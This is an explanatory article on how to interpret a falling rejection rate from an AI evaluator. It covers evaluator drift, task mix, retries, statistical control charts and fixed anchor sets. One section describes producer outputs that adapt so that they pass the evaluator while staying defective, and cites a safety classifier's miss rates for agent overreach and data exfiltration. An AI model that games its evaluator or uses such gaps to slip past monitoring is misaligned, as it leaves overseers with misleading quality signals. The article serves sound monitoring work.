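# Interpreting falling rejection rates from an AI evaluator

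## What a rejection rate measures, and why a fall has several explanations

An AI evaluator is an AI model that judges the outputs of another AI system, called the producer, and can reject them. The term covers the model, its instructions and its settings, because changing any of these can change the verdicts. Companies use evaluators to review code from AI agents, check answers before customers see them and stop an agent's riskier commands. Researchers use them to score models in tests, a practice they call "LLM-as-a-judge" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind chatbots). An evaluator can judge everything a producer makes, which people cannot do. The rejection rate is the share of judged outputs that the evaluator rejects, and it is easy to plot week by week.

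A rejection rate can fall because the producer has improved, because the evaluator has become more lenient, or because the outputs have come to fit what the evaluator checks while staying as faulty as before. The first explanation is the most natural, but all three can produce the same line on a chart.

Many evaluators can block an output but cannot approve one. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes an example. Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, reviews pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) and assesses whether each change is ready to approve. By default, a favourable assessment does not count towards the approvals a change needs before it can be added, although a setting can make it count. A pass therefore means only that the evaluator found no reason to reject the output, and nobody has yet vouched for it. In other systems, a pass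 is enough for the output to take effect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that in the auto mode of Claude Code, a coding agent, a classifier checks the agent's riskier actions, and any action that passes runs. A missed fault does its damage sooner in this design, but both designs are hard to measure for the same reason, which is that they record rejections but not most of the faults they miss.

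Evaluators of this kind usually work without ground truth, meaning that no later event settles whether each verdict was right. A weather forecast can be checked the next day, but a code change that passes review may carry a fault for years before anything breaks, and a summary that leaves out an important point may never lead to anything that reveals the omission. People can still label some outputs, but this costs money. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual situation, in which a large set of outputs has only the model's verdicts and a much smaller set also has human labels. Further evidence arrives late, when someone reverts a change or a customer complains, and it covers only the faults that somebody noticed.

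A defect is a fault that a careful, well-informed human reviewer would say should have led to rejection. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, also treat human judgment as the truth, and assume that reviewers either agree or settle their disagreements by a rule fixed beforehand. This is an idealisation. If careful reviewers still disagree, the number of defects is imprecise, and no calculation based on the evaluator's verdicts can make it more precise.

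### One observed number and three unknown ones

The rejection rate depends on three quantities. The defect rate is the share of judged outputs that have a defect, whether or not the evaluator notices. Sensitivity is the share of defective outputs that the evaluator rejects, and specificity is the share of sound outputs that it passes. Every rejection is either a defective output that the evaluator caught or a sound output that it turned down by mistake, so adding the two groups gives

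**rejection rate = defect rate × sensitivity + (1 − defect rate) × (1 − specificity)**

Chen and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both build on this identity, as does *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025). Lee and colleagues count a correct response as the "positive" case, so what they call sensitivity is called specificity here.

Suppose an evaluator checks 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are defective. It catches 80 of the 100, so its sensitivity is 80%. It also rejects 36 of the 900 sound outputs, so its specificity is 96%. In total it rejects 116 outputs, a rejection rate of 11.6%. The other 884 outputs pass, and 20 of them are defective. The share of passed outputs that are defective is the escape rate, here 2.3%, and for most purposes it is the number people care about. The dashboard shows the 116 rejections but not the escape rate.

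Even at this baseline, the evaluator rejects 16 more outputs than are defective, because it wrongly rejects 36 good outputs and misses 20 defective ones. With this sensitivity and specificity, the rejection rate would overstate the defect rate whenever fewer than about 17% of outputs were defective, and understate it above that. Lee and colleagues derive this two-way bias in general form.

How much the rejection rate changes depends on which unknown changes. If the defect rate falls by one percentage point, from 10% to 9%, the evaluator rejects 7.6 fewer outputs per 1,000. A one-point fall in sensitivity removes one rejection, while a one-point rise in specificity removes nine, because nine outputs in ten are sound. If the evaluator stopped making false rejections and changed in no other way, rejections would fall from 116 to 80 per 1,000 with no change in the producer. If the producer stopped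 making defects instead, the evaluator would still reject 40 outputs per 1,000.

The figure of 7.6 comes from Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, or 0.76 here. Collot and colleagues show that an evaluator scales any true change in the defect rate by J, so a real drop of ten points would appear as a drop of 7.6. This holds only while sensitivity and specificity stay constant, which is in doubt when a rejection rate falls over time.

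Collot and colleagues also use a real safety test to show how much the choice of evaluator matters. Two judges reviewed the same 1,000 outputs, 83 of which contained violations. One judge flagged 196 outputs and caught 63 of the violations. The other flagged 116 and caught 47. Switching from the stricter judge to the other would have lowered the rejection rate from 19.6% to 11.6% on identical outputs. The worked example also has 116 rejections, but they contain 80 real defects.

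The ratio between rejection rates measured on two dates can be right even when both rates are wrong, provided the evaluator's sensitivity is the same on both dates and false alarms are negligible. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) makes this argument for a judge that raised very few false alarms (at most 3 in 200 against either of two comparison models) but missed many of the state-aligned answers it was looking for. The paper therefore treats its measured prevalence of 10.91% as a lower bound, but the ratio between two such rates can still be right because the unknown sensitivity appears in both and cancels. Neither condition is safe to assume for an evaluator watched over months. In the worked example, false rejections alone are enough to make the ratio wrong, as the case of better outputs below shows.

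### Three ways from 116 to 60

Suppose that some time later the evaluator rejects 60 outputs in 1,000.

In case A the outputs are better, with only 26 defective. The evaluator catches 21 of them and wrongly rejects 39 of the 974 sound ones. Sensitivity and specificity are the same as before, apart from rounding.

In case B the evaluator has become more lenient. There are still 100 defective outputs, but it now catches 42, and its false rejections have dropped to 18. This is evaluator drift, a change over time in how the evaluator judges the same outputs. A new model version or an edit to the instructions can cause it.

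Case C is adaptation, a change in outputs that makes them pass more often without making them better, whether or not anyone intended it. Again, 100 outputs are defective, but 75 of them have a new kind of defect, and the evaluator catches only 4 of those 75. It still catches 80% of the familiar defects (20 of 25) and makes 36 false rejections, as before.

| Case | Defective outputs | Defects caught | Sound outputs rejected | Total rejections | Defects among passed outputs | Escape rate |
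|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 80 | 36 | 116 | 20 of 884 | 2.3% |
| A: better outputs | 26 | 21 | 39 | 60 | 5 of 940 | 0.5% |
| B: more lenient evaluator | 100 | 42 | 18 | 60 | 58 of 940 | 6.2% |
| C: adaptation | 100 | 24 | 36 | 60 | 76 of 940 | 8.1% |

All three cases produce 60 rejections, but the number of defects that get through is 5, 58 or 76. Compared with the baseline of 20, the first is a large improvement and the other two are much worse. Even in the good case, the rejection rate understates the improvement. Rejections fell by 48% while defects fell by 74%, because the false rejections remained. Each case also changes only one of three unknowns. A single observed number can't determine all three, so many combinations of changes would also produce 60 rejections.

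The evidence that is easiest to collect does not help much, and some of it is misleading. Complaints about unfair rejections are one example. False rejections rise from 36 to 39 with better outputs, stay at 36 under adaptation, and fall to 18 only when the evaluator has become lenient, so people will have the least to complain about in a case where many defects are passing. Checking the rejected outputs by hand has a similar weakness. At baseline 69% of rejections are justified, and under the lenient evaluator 70% are, so the check would not reveal the leniency. The figure is 35% with better outputs and 40% under adaptation, which barely separates those two cases. A reviewer who read all 60 rejections in each would find 21 real defects in the first and 24 in the second. The two cases differ almost entirely in the outputs that passed.

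Adaptation is possible because sensitivity is an average over the kinds of defect that occur. In case C the evaluator is no worse at anything it used to do, but its overall sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 24%. Measured catch rates also vary by kind of defect. Anthropic reports that the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted, but only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle data out. The classifier's overall sensitivity would therefore change with the proportions of the two. At the extreme, the rejection rate can carry no information about the defects in question. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automated gate that flagged none of 100 test conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

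Falling rejection rates are also hard to interpret when the reviewers are human, and one recent case has almost the same numbers as the worked example. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers of pull requests from AI coding agents through 11,429 reviews over seven months. The reviewers requested changes in 11.2% of the first tenth of their reviews and 5.6% of the last tenth, while approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%. Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from good experience to trust the agents, approved more because their backlog was growing, or begun approving out of habit. They favour habit, mainly because inline comments per review fell by 22%.

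Yu and colleagues made sensible checks. The typical pull request did not get smaller, which counts against the tasks having become easier, though size is a crude measure of difficulty. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But better code from the agents would also have drawn fewer comments and raised approval for agents alone. The evidence against that explanation is that approval tracked each reviewer's accumulated experience more closely than the calendar date. This evidence is fairly thin, since experience and date rise together within any one reviewer's record and the median reviewer had 17 reviews. Yu and colleagues concede that they had no direct measure of code quality over time, and that if the agents did improve, the extra approvals were reasonable.

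### Duller causes to rule out first

It helps to check whether the fall has a more mundane cause before investigating leniency or adaptation. Such causes are common and often easy to find, because the evidence is in logs and settings the team already has.

A rejection rate can fall because the mix of tasks has changed. Suppose the evaluator rejects 18% of outputs on hard tasks and 2% on easy ones. With 600 hard tasks and 400 easy ones, it makes 108 + 8 = 116 rejections. If the next 1,000 outputs come from 250 hard tasks and 750 easy ones, it makes 45 + 15 = 60, although the rate for each type is unchanged. The second batch may well contain fewer defects overall, but the producer is no better at either kind of task, and the rejection rate will rise again when the hard tasks return.

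Gaps between task types can be much wider than that. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of its requests to run a particular action. If plans fell from 24% of all requests to 8%, the combined rejection rate would fall from about 11.6% to about 5.9%, even with both individual rates unchanged. These reviewers are people, but the same arithmetic applies to an AI evaluator. Splitting the rate by task type shows this effect only if the types are narrow enough, because the tasks in a category such as "bug fixes" can get easier while its label stays the same.

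The denominator can change too. An evaluator may time out, or decline to judge when it has too little evidence. Suppose it judges 517 of 1,000 outputs and rejects its usual 11.6% of those, or 60 outputs. A dashboard that divides by 1,000 will show 6.0%. Dividing by judged outputs, as the definition requires, fixes this error. But the rate can still fall if the evaluator skips the difficult outputs, because the ones it judges are then easier. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating closed-loop AI systems, warns that abstentions may be concentrated in rare, low-traffic components, whose failures then systematically escape evaluation. It recommends publishing two figures side by side, one for the cases where the evaluator had sufficient evidence and one for all the cases it was supposed to handle.

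Growing coverage can have a similar effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. The share of pull requests that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The study does not give a rejection rate for the AI reviewers, but rates from the start and the end would cover different sets of pull requests, and there is little reason to think the two sets were alike. The share of pull requests that developers eventually merged stayed nearly flat, slipping from 91% to 85%, but the study does not treat this as a sign of steady quality because "the gate itself has changed".

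The same study shows how volume can dilute a rate. Pull requests that revert an earlier change rose 1.4-fold per developer, while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold. Reverts therefore fell by about a fifth as a share of the total, even though there were 40% more of them per developer. Anyone who deals with the consequences of defects should plot the counts next to the rates.

An evaluator can become more lenient because someone changed its threshold. Many evaluators score each output and reject those below a cut-off, so lowering the cut-off lets through more defects and more sound outputs. Changing the instructions or the order of the checks has a similar effect. Claude Code's auto mode shows how large the effect can be. Its fast first filter alone blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A second stage re-examines whatever the filter flagged, and the two together block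 only 0.4% of harmless actions but miss 17% of dangerous ones. If 10% of actions are dangerous, adding the second stage lowers the rejection rate from 17.0% to 8.7% without any change in the agent's behaviour. (The error rates for harmless and dangerous actions come from different collections of actions, so this is only an illustration.) Whether the change was worth making depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and it may well have been for an agent that would otherwise keep interrupting its user. Whoever makes such a change knows the date and can mark it on the chart.

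Retries are the last of these explanations, and the easiest to overlook. When an evaluator rejects an output, the producer often revises it and submits it again. Suppose the evaluator rejects 116 of 1,000 outputs, the producer resubmits all 116, and 56 pass the second time while 60 fail again. The rejection rate is 11.6% if only first attempts count, and 6.0% if only the final verdict on each task counts. If every submission counts, there are 176 rejections in 1,116 submissions, or 15.8%, though the rate would have been 10.4% if all the retries had passed. The whole fall from 116 to 60 can therefore come from a change in the counting rule or, if the dashboard records final verdicts, from a change in how often the producer retries. First attempts make the cleanest series. The 56 outputs that passed on the second try are also worth examining separately, since the producer may have repaired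 them or may only have found wording that gets past the evaluator.

### Which tests separate which causes

Once the more mundane causes have been ruled out, the remaining explanations are chance, better outputs, a more lenient evaluator and adaptation. A control chart plots the rate with limits for how much it should vary by chance, so it tests only the first of these. The other tests each need something besides the rate. The anchor set is a fixed collection of outputs with human labels. The reference evaluator is a second evaluator, usually a stronger one, that the producer has not been trained or tuned against. The holdout sample consists of current outputs, drawn at random and labelled by people, that nobody uses to tune either system. The tests should give the following results for the three cases in the worked example.

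| Test | A: better outputs | B: more lenient evaluator | C: adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control chart of the rejection rate | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Current evaluator re-scores the anchor set | Same verdicts as before | Fewer rejections | Same verdicts as before |
| People label a random sample of passed outputs | Fewer defects than before | More defects | More defects |
| Defect rate estimated from the verdicts and a current holdout sample | Falls | Steady | Steady |
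| Reference evaluator judges current outputs | Fewer rejections | About as many as before | About as many, if it detects the new defects |

No single test in the table distinguishes all three cases. Re-scoring the anchor set identifies a lenient evaluator but gives the same result for better outputs and for adaptation, which are the best and worst of the three cases. Labels on passed outputs identify better outputs but don't separate the other two cases. Using both tests identifies each of the pure cases. For example, if verdicts on the anchor set have held steady but defects among passed outputs have increased, the outputs have adapted. If there are no labels, comparing several evaluators can partly substitute for the reference evaluator, but they may all miss the same defects.

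## Charting the rate to see whether the fall is more than chance

An evaluator that rejects 11.6% of outputs on average might reject 108 in 1,000 one week and 125 the next, although nothing has changed. It makes sense to check whether a fall is larger than this ordinary variation before looking for a cause. Manufacturers have asked the same question about defective parts for a century. The usual starting point is still the control chart designed by Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories. He sketched it in a memorandum of May 1924, according to *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

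### The chart for a proportion

Statisticians call the version for a share, such as a rejection rate, a p-chart. It begins with a baseline period, a stretch of past weeks in which, as far as anyone knows, neither the producer nor the evaluator changed. Dividing all the rejections in that period by all the outputs judged gives the centre line, p̄. The limits lie three standard errors above and below it. The standard error is the typical distance by which chance alone moves one week's rate away from the centre line, and it shrinks as the number of outputs per week, n, grows:

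**limits = p̄ ± 3 × √(p̄ × (1 − p̄) / n)**

With a baseline of 11.6% and 1,000 outputs a week, the standard error is about 1.0 percentage point and the limits are 8.6% and 14.6%. A week at 6.0% is five and a half standard errors below the centre line, so chance is not a plausible explanation. With 100 outputs a week, the standard error is 3.2 points and the limits are 2.0% and 21.2%, so 6.0% is well inside them. A rate of 6.0% would fall below the lower limit only if the evaluator judged at least 295 outputs a week.

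NIST divides control charting into two phases. In Phase I, the analyst computes limits from historical data, investigates any points outside them, discards those that don't belong, and recomputes the limits. In Phase II, the analyst compares new data with those limits as it arrives. Recomputing the limits every week from the latest data would hide a slow decline, because the centre line would fall too.

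The choice of three standard errors is a convention. If a measurement follows the normal distribution, about 0.27% of points fall outside these limits by chance, and NIST's *What are Control Charts?* calls a standard of roughly two in a thousand "purely arbitrary". The right limits depend on how disruptive a needless investigation would be. A team that can check its logs in an hour may reasonably use narrower limits than a factory that has to stop a production line.

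The true rate may have changed even if a point is inside the limits. Suppose it has fallen to 6.0%, and the evaluator judges 100 outputs a week. A point falls below the limit only if the evaluator rejects one output or none, which has a probability of about 1.5% in any week. On average, the chart would take 66 weeks to signal the fall, but only about eight weeks to signal a rise of the same size, to 17.2%. P-charts with small weekly samples are slower to detect a fall because counts vary less when the rate is low, so they seldom drop below the lower limit. Grouping the outputs by month helps, since the lower limit for 400 outputs is 6.8%, but then the chart cannot show the fall until the month is over.

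### Charts that accumulate small deviations

A p-chart treats each week separately, so eight slightly low weeks in a row produce no signal if none of them crosses a limit, though a reader may notice the pattern. Two other charts combine evidence across weeks.

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the shortfalls. To detect a fall, let xₜ be the number of rejections in week t, and start from S₀ = 0:

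**Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (centre − xₜ) − k)**

Subtracting the allowance k each week keeps ordinary variation from accumulating in the sum. The sum never drops below zero, so a run of high weeks cannot offset a later fall. The chart signals when the sum exceeds a decision limit, h. As a rule of thumb, NIST suggests setting k to half the shift that the user wants to detect and h to about four or five standard errors.

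The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, is a running average in which older weeks count for less and less. It starts at the centre line, and each week it moves a fraction λ of the way towards the new count:

**Eₜ = λ × xₜ + (1 − λ) × Eₜ₋₁**

Averaging reduces the variation, so the limits are closer to the centre, at three standard errors multiplied by √(λ / (2 − λ)). Users typically set λ between 0.2 and 0.3. At 0.2 the square root is one third, so the limits are one ordinary standard error from the centre.

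The table below applies both charts to an invented slow decline at 1,000 outputs a week. The centre is 116 and the standard error about 10, so k is 5 (to detect a shift of one standard error) and h is 40. The EWMA's lower limit is 105.9.

| Week | Rejections per 1,000 | CUSUM (signals above 40) | EWMA (signals below 105.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 114 | 0 | 115.6 |
| 2 | 109 | 2 | 114.3 |
| 3 | 111 | 2 | 113.6 |
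| 4 | 104 | 9 | 111.7 |
| 5 | 106 | 14 | 110.6 |
| 6 | 100 | 25 | 108.4 |
| 7 | 103 | 33 | 107.4 |
| 8 | 97 | 47 | 105.3 |

Both charts signal in week 8. The p-chart never signals, because its lower limit is 86 and no week comes close. The CUSUM also gives a rough date for the start of the decline, since the sum was last at zero in week 1.

The same method also works for the team with only 100 outputs a week. To detect a fall from 11.6 rejections a week to 6.0, the team sets k at half the difference, 2.8, and h at four standard errors, 12.8. If the evaluator then rejects exactly six outputs each week, the sum grows by 2.8 a week and passes 12.8 in the fifth week, whereas the p-chart needed more than a year.

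### Run length, and the cost of looking repeatedly

Quality engineers compare charts by their average run length, the average number of points plotted before the chart signals. It should be long when nothing has changed and short when something has. NIST tabulates it for a plain Shewhart chart and for CUSUMs with k at half a standard error, assuming normally distributed measurements:

| Shift in the mean, in standard errors | Plain chart | CUSUM, h = 4 | CUSUM, h = 5 |
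|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (every signal is false) | 371 | 336 | 930 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 27 | 30 |
| 1 | 44 | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM columns are for a chart that detects shifts in one direction only, while the plain chart has two limits, so their false-alarm figures are not exactly comparable. The CUSUM chart still clearly detects small shifts sooner. The plain chart is at least as quick for shifts of three standard errors or more, and a fall from 116 to 60 rejections in 1,000 outputs a week is well above that threshold.

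A false alarm every 371 points is tolerable when the points are weekly, because it comes about once every seven years. If a dashboard plots a point every hour, the same limits produce a false alarm about every 15 days. A team that keeps thirty weekly charts, one for each kind of task, should expect a false alarm on one of them about every 12 weeks.

The problem is much worse for anyone who runs an ordinary significance test each week and reacts when the p-value drops below 0.05. That threshold limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% for one test. Over 20 independent weekly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and over a year it is 93%. Pooling all the data so far and testing the growing total only makes the risk grow more slowly, because the tests overlap. The standardised difference keeps fluctuating and will eventually cross any fixed threshold, so a person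 who checks after every output and stops at the first "significant" result is certain to find one, even if nothing has changed.

An anytime-valid test avoids this, because its error guarantee holds however often people look and whenever they decide to stop. One such test uses an e-process, which can be thought of as a gambler's wealth. The gambler starts with one unit and bets on each output against the hypothesis that the rejection rate is still 11.6% or higher. The bets must be fair or unfavourable if that hypothesis is true, so a large fortune is evidence that it is false. By Ville's inequality, if the hypothesis is true, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Raising the alarm when the wealth reaches 20 therefore keeps the risk of a false alarm to at most 5% over the whole life of the chart.

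Suppose the gambler suspects that the rate has fallen to 6.0%. Each rejection multiplies the wealth by 0.060/0.116, or about 0.52, and each pass multiplies it by 0.940/0.884, or about 1.06. If the true rate is 11.6%, the average multiplier is one. A week with 6 rejections in 100 outputs multiplies the wealth by about 6.2, and a second such week takes it to 38, past the threshold of 20. An ordinary week with 12 rejections multiplies the wealth by about 0.08.

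As that last figure shows, almost nothing is left of the original stake after a year of ordinary weeks, so a real fall would have to continue for a long time before the wealth recovered. One remedy is to hold back part of the stake and place a fresh bet each week, which keeps the guarantee but slows detection. A CUSUM avoids this problem by returning to zero whenever the evidence for a fall runs out. It responds quickly to a late change but will eventually raise a false alarm, which is why its designers speak of run lengths. For an evaluator that may run for years, a CUSUM with a long run length is probably more practical. The e-process suits a question with a definite start, such as whether the rate has fallen since a particular release.

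### What breaks these charts

All the limits above assume that the verdicts are independent, but AI outputs often violate this assumption. An agent that misunderstands a task may repeat the same fault in ten files. If 1,000 outputs come in 100 batches of ten, and each batch passes or fails as a whole, there are only 100 independent results. The correct limits are then 2.0% and 21.2%, so a week at 6.0% is no longer a signal. Even a correlation of 0.1 between outputs in the same batch widens the limits from 8.6% and 14.6% to 7.4% and 15.8%.

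The same flaw also causes trouble at large volumes. At a million outputs a week, the formula gives limits of 11.5% and 11.7%, and almost any real process will move outside them because of holidays, new customers and other things that aren't changes in quality. *Assistant Binomial and Poisson Capability*, a technical paper from the statistical software maker Minitab, recommends a variant called the Laney P′ chart when the observed variation does not match what the formula predicts. It rescales the limits by the variation observed between periods. An individuals chart, which NIST also describes, doesn't use the formula at all. It treats each week's rate as a single measurement and estimates the standard deviation from the average change from week to week. For an evaluator with large volumes, either chart is likely to be safer than the textbook p-chart.

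Rates near zero cause a different problem. The lower limit is above zero only if n exceeds 9 × (1 − p̄)/p̄. At a baseline of 11.6% this takes 69 outputs, but at 1% it takes almost 900, and at 0.1% almost 9,000. With fewer outputs, no fall can trigger a signal, even if the evaluator stops rejecting entirely. The usual solution is to chart the gap between rejections, measured as the number of outputs that pass before the next one fails. At a baseline of 1% the gap averages about 100 outputs. A run of 658 passes has a probability of about 0.13%, which is roughly the chance of falling below a three-standard-error limit under the normal distribution. Someone watching the gap can therefore react as soon as the 658th output in a row passes, without waiting for the reporting period to end.

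A change in the task mix can also push a pooled rate outside its limits. Separate charts for each kind of task avoid this, but they have smaller samples and give more false alarms. An alternative is to adjust a single chart for the mix. In 2000, Steiner and colleagues devised a CUSUM for surgical deaths that allows for how ill each patient was before the operation, so that a surgeon who takes on harder cases does not look worse for it. An evaluator's chart could likewise compare each verdict with the usual rejection rate for that kind of task. In a week of mostly easy tasks, the chart would then stay flat unless rejections fell by more than expected for that mix.

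The baseline is perhaps the easiest part to get wrong. If it covers five weeks at 14.0% followed by five at 9.2%, the average is 11.6%, and at 1,000 outputs a week all ten points lie inside the resulting limits. Later weeks at 9.2% would then look normal, although the rate had fallen by a third before monitoring began. NIST warns that if the first 25 of 30 points lie above the centre line and the last five below it, the pattern needs explaining even though no point has crossed a limit.

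A baseline can also be too short. One week of 1,000 outputs leaves the centre line uncertain by about a percentage point, while 20 such weeks reduce this to about a quarter of a point. Wu and Apley (2026), in *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts*, discuss the problem for a more elaborate chart whose limit comes directly from the most extreme values in a reference sample. To achieve a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, that sample must contain far more than 1,000 observations. They propose estimating the limit more accurately by repeatedly resampling the available data.

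### When the inspector makes the mistakes

A factory p-chart plots the proportion of items that inspectors report as defective, but inspectors sometimes pass bad items and reject good ones. In 1980, the industrial engineer Kenneth Case worked out how these errors affect the chart. He considered control limits based on a target defect rate and limits based on the inspectors' own error-prone data. The worked example shows why the distinction matters.

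Suppose a team knows that 10% of outputs are normally defective and sets the chart's limits around that figure. At 1,000 outputs a week, the limits are 7.2% and 12.8%. But the evaluator's errors put its rejection rate at 11.6% on average, so the rate would exceed the upper limit roughly one week in nine even if the defect rate stayed at 10%. Limits based on the evaluator's own past verdicts avoid these excess false alarms, but the chart is less sensitive than it would be with a perfect evaluator. With a perfect evaluator, the defect rate would need to fall from 10% to about 7.2% for the expected rejection rate to reach the lower limit. With this evaluator, the defect rate would need to fall to 6.0%, because the expected rejection rate changes by only 0.76 percentage points for each one-point change in the defect rate.

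Case proposed a compensating p-chart, designed to bring the probability of a signal at each true defect rate closer to what the user intended. *An np-control chart for inspection errors and repeated classifications* (2011) recommends larger samples, or classifying each item more than once, to reduce the effect of inspection errors. (An np-chart plots the number of defective items, while a p-chart plots their share.) For an AI evaluator, repetition would remove only the mistakes that vary from run to run, not a consistent failure to detect a certain kind of defect.

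Compensating for the evaluator's errors also requires knowing its error rates, which may have changed. Case examined error rates that vary, but a chart can account for that variation only if someone supplies information about it. If the evaluator has become more lenient, a chart corrected with last year's sensitivity and specificity will make it look as if the producer has improved.

A point below the lower limit deserves as much attention as one above the upper limit, because a careless inspector or a badly adjusted gauge lowers the number of reported defects just as a better process does. NIST recommends an investigation whenever a point falls outside either limit. The investigation should begin with the evaluator, since a change there would also make every later point on the chart hard to interpret.

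### Charts on machine-learning systems

Researchers now apply these charts to machine learning, usually to detect when a model no longer fits the world it operates in. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, point out that a popular drift detector called the Page-Hinkley test is mathematically the same as a CUSUM. Quality engineers fix the centre line from a baseline and set the decision limit to achieve a chosen run length, whereas users of the Page-Hinkley test more often use the average of all the data so far as the centre line. The literature on drift detection also has little discussion of how much the process varies. The quality engineers' practice works better for a slowly falling rejection rate, because a running average absorbs part of the decline.

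Franck and colleagues built a CUSUM that detects when a model's stated probabilities stop matching how often events occur. They applied it to an image classifier that separates vehicles from animals, because new subtypes of vehicle might appear after training. The method requires no access to the model's internals, which would make it convenient for an evaluator that gives a probability with each verdict, but it does require the correct label for each image. Wu and Apley's chart also requires true outcomes. For each new case, it measures how the model's parameters would have to change to fit that case better, then applies a multivariate EWMA to the results. They chose this approach partly because a chart of a model's error rate can miss a change that leaves overall accuracy about the same.

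Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 academic and industry sources, note that true outcomes are often unavailable in live systems, and that shifts in a model's inputs or predictions then serve as proxies for its performance. A rejection rate is one such proxy, and it can stay level while quality falls. Suppose defects doubled from 100 to 200 in 1,000 outputs and the evaluator's sensitivity fell from 80% to 42%. The evaluator would reject 116 outputs both before the change (80 defective and 36 sound) and after it (84 defective and 32 sound). The number of defects it passed would rise from 20 to 116, but a chart of the rejection rate would show no change.

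When a chart signals a change, its most useful output is an estimate of the date the change began. The team can compare that date with when someone changed the evaluator's instructions, switched to a new model version or released a new producer. If the rate dropped sharply on the day the instructions were edited, the edit is a strong candidate for the cause. A gradual decline is harder to match, because the estimated start may be off by weeks, and a team that releases something every few days will always find a release nearby. If a new evaluator and a new producer went live on the same day, the team can't tell from the chart which one caused the fall, even if the date is exact.

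## Testing the evaluator on a fixed set of labelled outputs

An anchor set can show whether the evaluator has changed, even if a new producer went live on the same day. The set's outputs and their human labels stay fixed, so if the current evaluator's results on them differ from earlier results, the cause is either a change in the evaluator or random variation between runs.

Suppose the set contains 100 defective outputs and 100 sound ones, all produced before rejections fell. At baseline, the evaluator rejects about 80 of the defective outputs and 4 of the sound ones. If the outputs have since improved (case A) or adapted (case C), it will still reject about 80 and 4. If the evaluator has become more lenient (case B), it will reject about 42 and 2, so we can detect the change without labelling any new outputs.

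Everything the evaluator reads has to stay fixed too. A code reviewer that searches the rest of a codebase, or a fact-checker that searches the web, may reach a different verdict on an old output because the code or web pages it finds have changed, so the team needs to store that material with each anchor. The anchors should also be evaluated with the same instructions, threshold and settings as live outputs, or the test will measure a different evaluator from the one in use.

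### How an evaluator changes

The simplest cause of a falling rejection rate is an edit to the evaluator's instructions. Zhu's *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, describes an evaluator that scored the same eight stored outputs under three versions of its prompt. The mean score went from 0.0 to 8.0 to 10.0, out of 10. All eight outputs failed a structure check under the first version, and none failed it under the other two. A team that saw only the scores could easily have concluded that the producer had gone from useless to perfect. Eight outputs from a single model are too few to show how large such jumps usually are. Zhu recommends keeping the evaluator's version fixed and never pooling results across versions.

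In a larger example, *MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model at the retailer Target that scores product recommendations from 1 to 10 and raises an alert for scores of 3 or below. The team rewrote the scoring instructions so that software could parse the answers more reliably and to reduce the alerts to a number reviewers could handle. On about 420 recommendations that people had labelled, the alert rate fell from 24.1% to 20.3%, and the share of bad recommendations caught fell from 75% to 58%. These rates imply that correct alerts fell from 58 to 45 and false alerts only from 43 to 40, so the edit mostly removed correct alerts.

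The effect also varied by type of recommendation. For substitute products, the share of bad recommendations caught fell from 63% to 32%. For related products, the type Target monitors most, the share of alerts that were correct rose from 67% to 76%. A team that looks only at its total anchor score could miss changes like these, so it should break the results down by type of output.

An evaluator also changes when someone replaces its underlying model or the provider updates it without notice. The new version can be more lenient, although people often expect newer models to judge more strictly. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. Gemma 4 seemed slightly stricter than Gemma 3, but the difference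 on the main pool of proposals could have been due to chance.

Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score. With scores like these, any cut-off would reject either nearly everything or nearly nothing. The model still wrote a different explanation for each proposal, so someone who read the explanations would probably have thought it was working. When asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the clean ones.

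Some updates barely change an evaluator's accuracy. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that successive releases of MiniMax's models differed by at most 0.022 in accuracy, and none of the nine comparisons was statistically significant. But an evaluator can keep the same accuracy while making fewer false rejections and missing more defects.

The same model can also behave differently depending on how its provider runs it. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a notice in which Anthropic said that an update to the software that runs Claude Opus 4.1 had worsened its responses to some requests for 56.5 hours in August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's responses in August and early September, and says that the first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal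 variation in user feedback.

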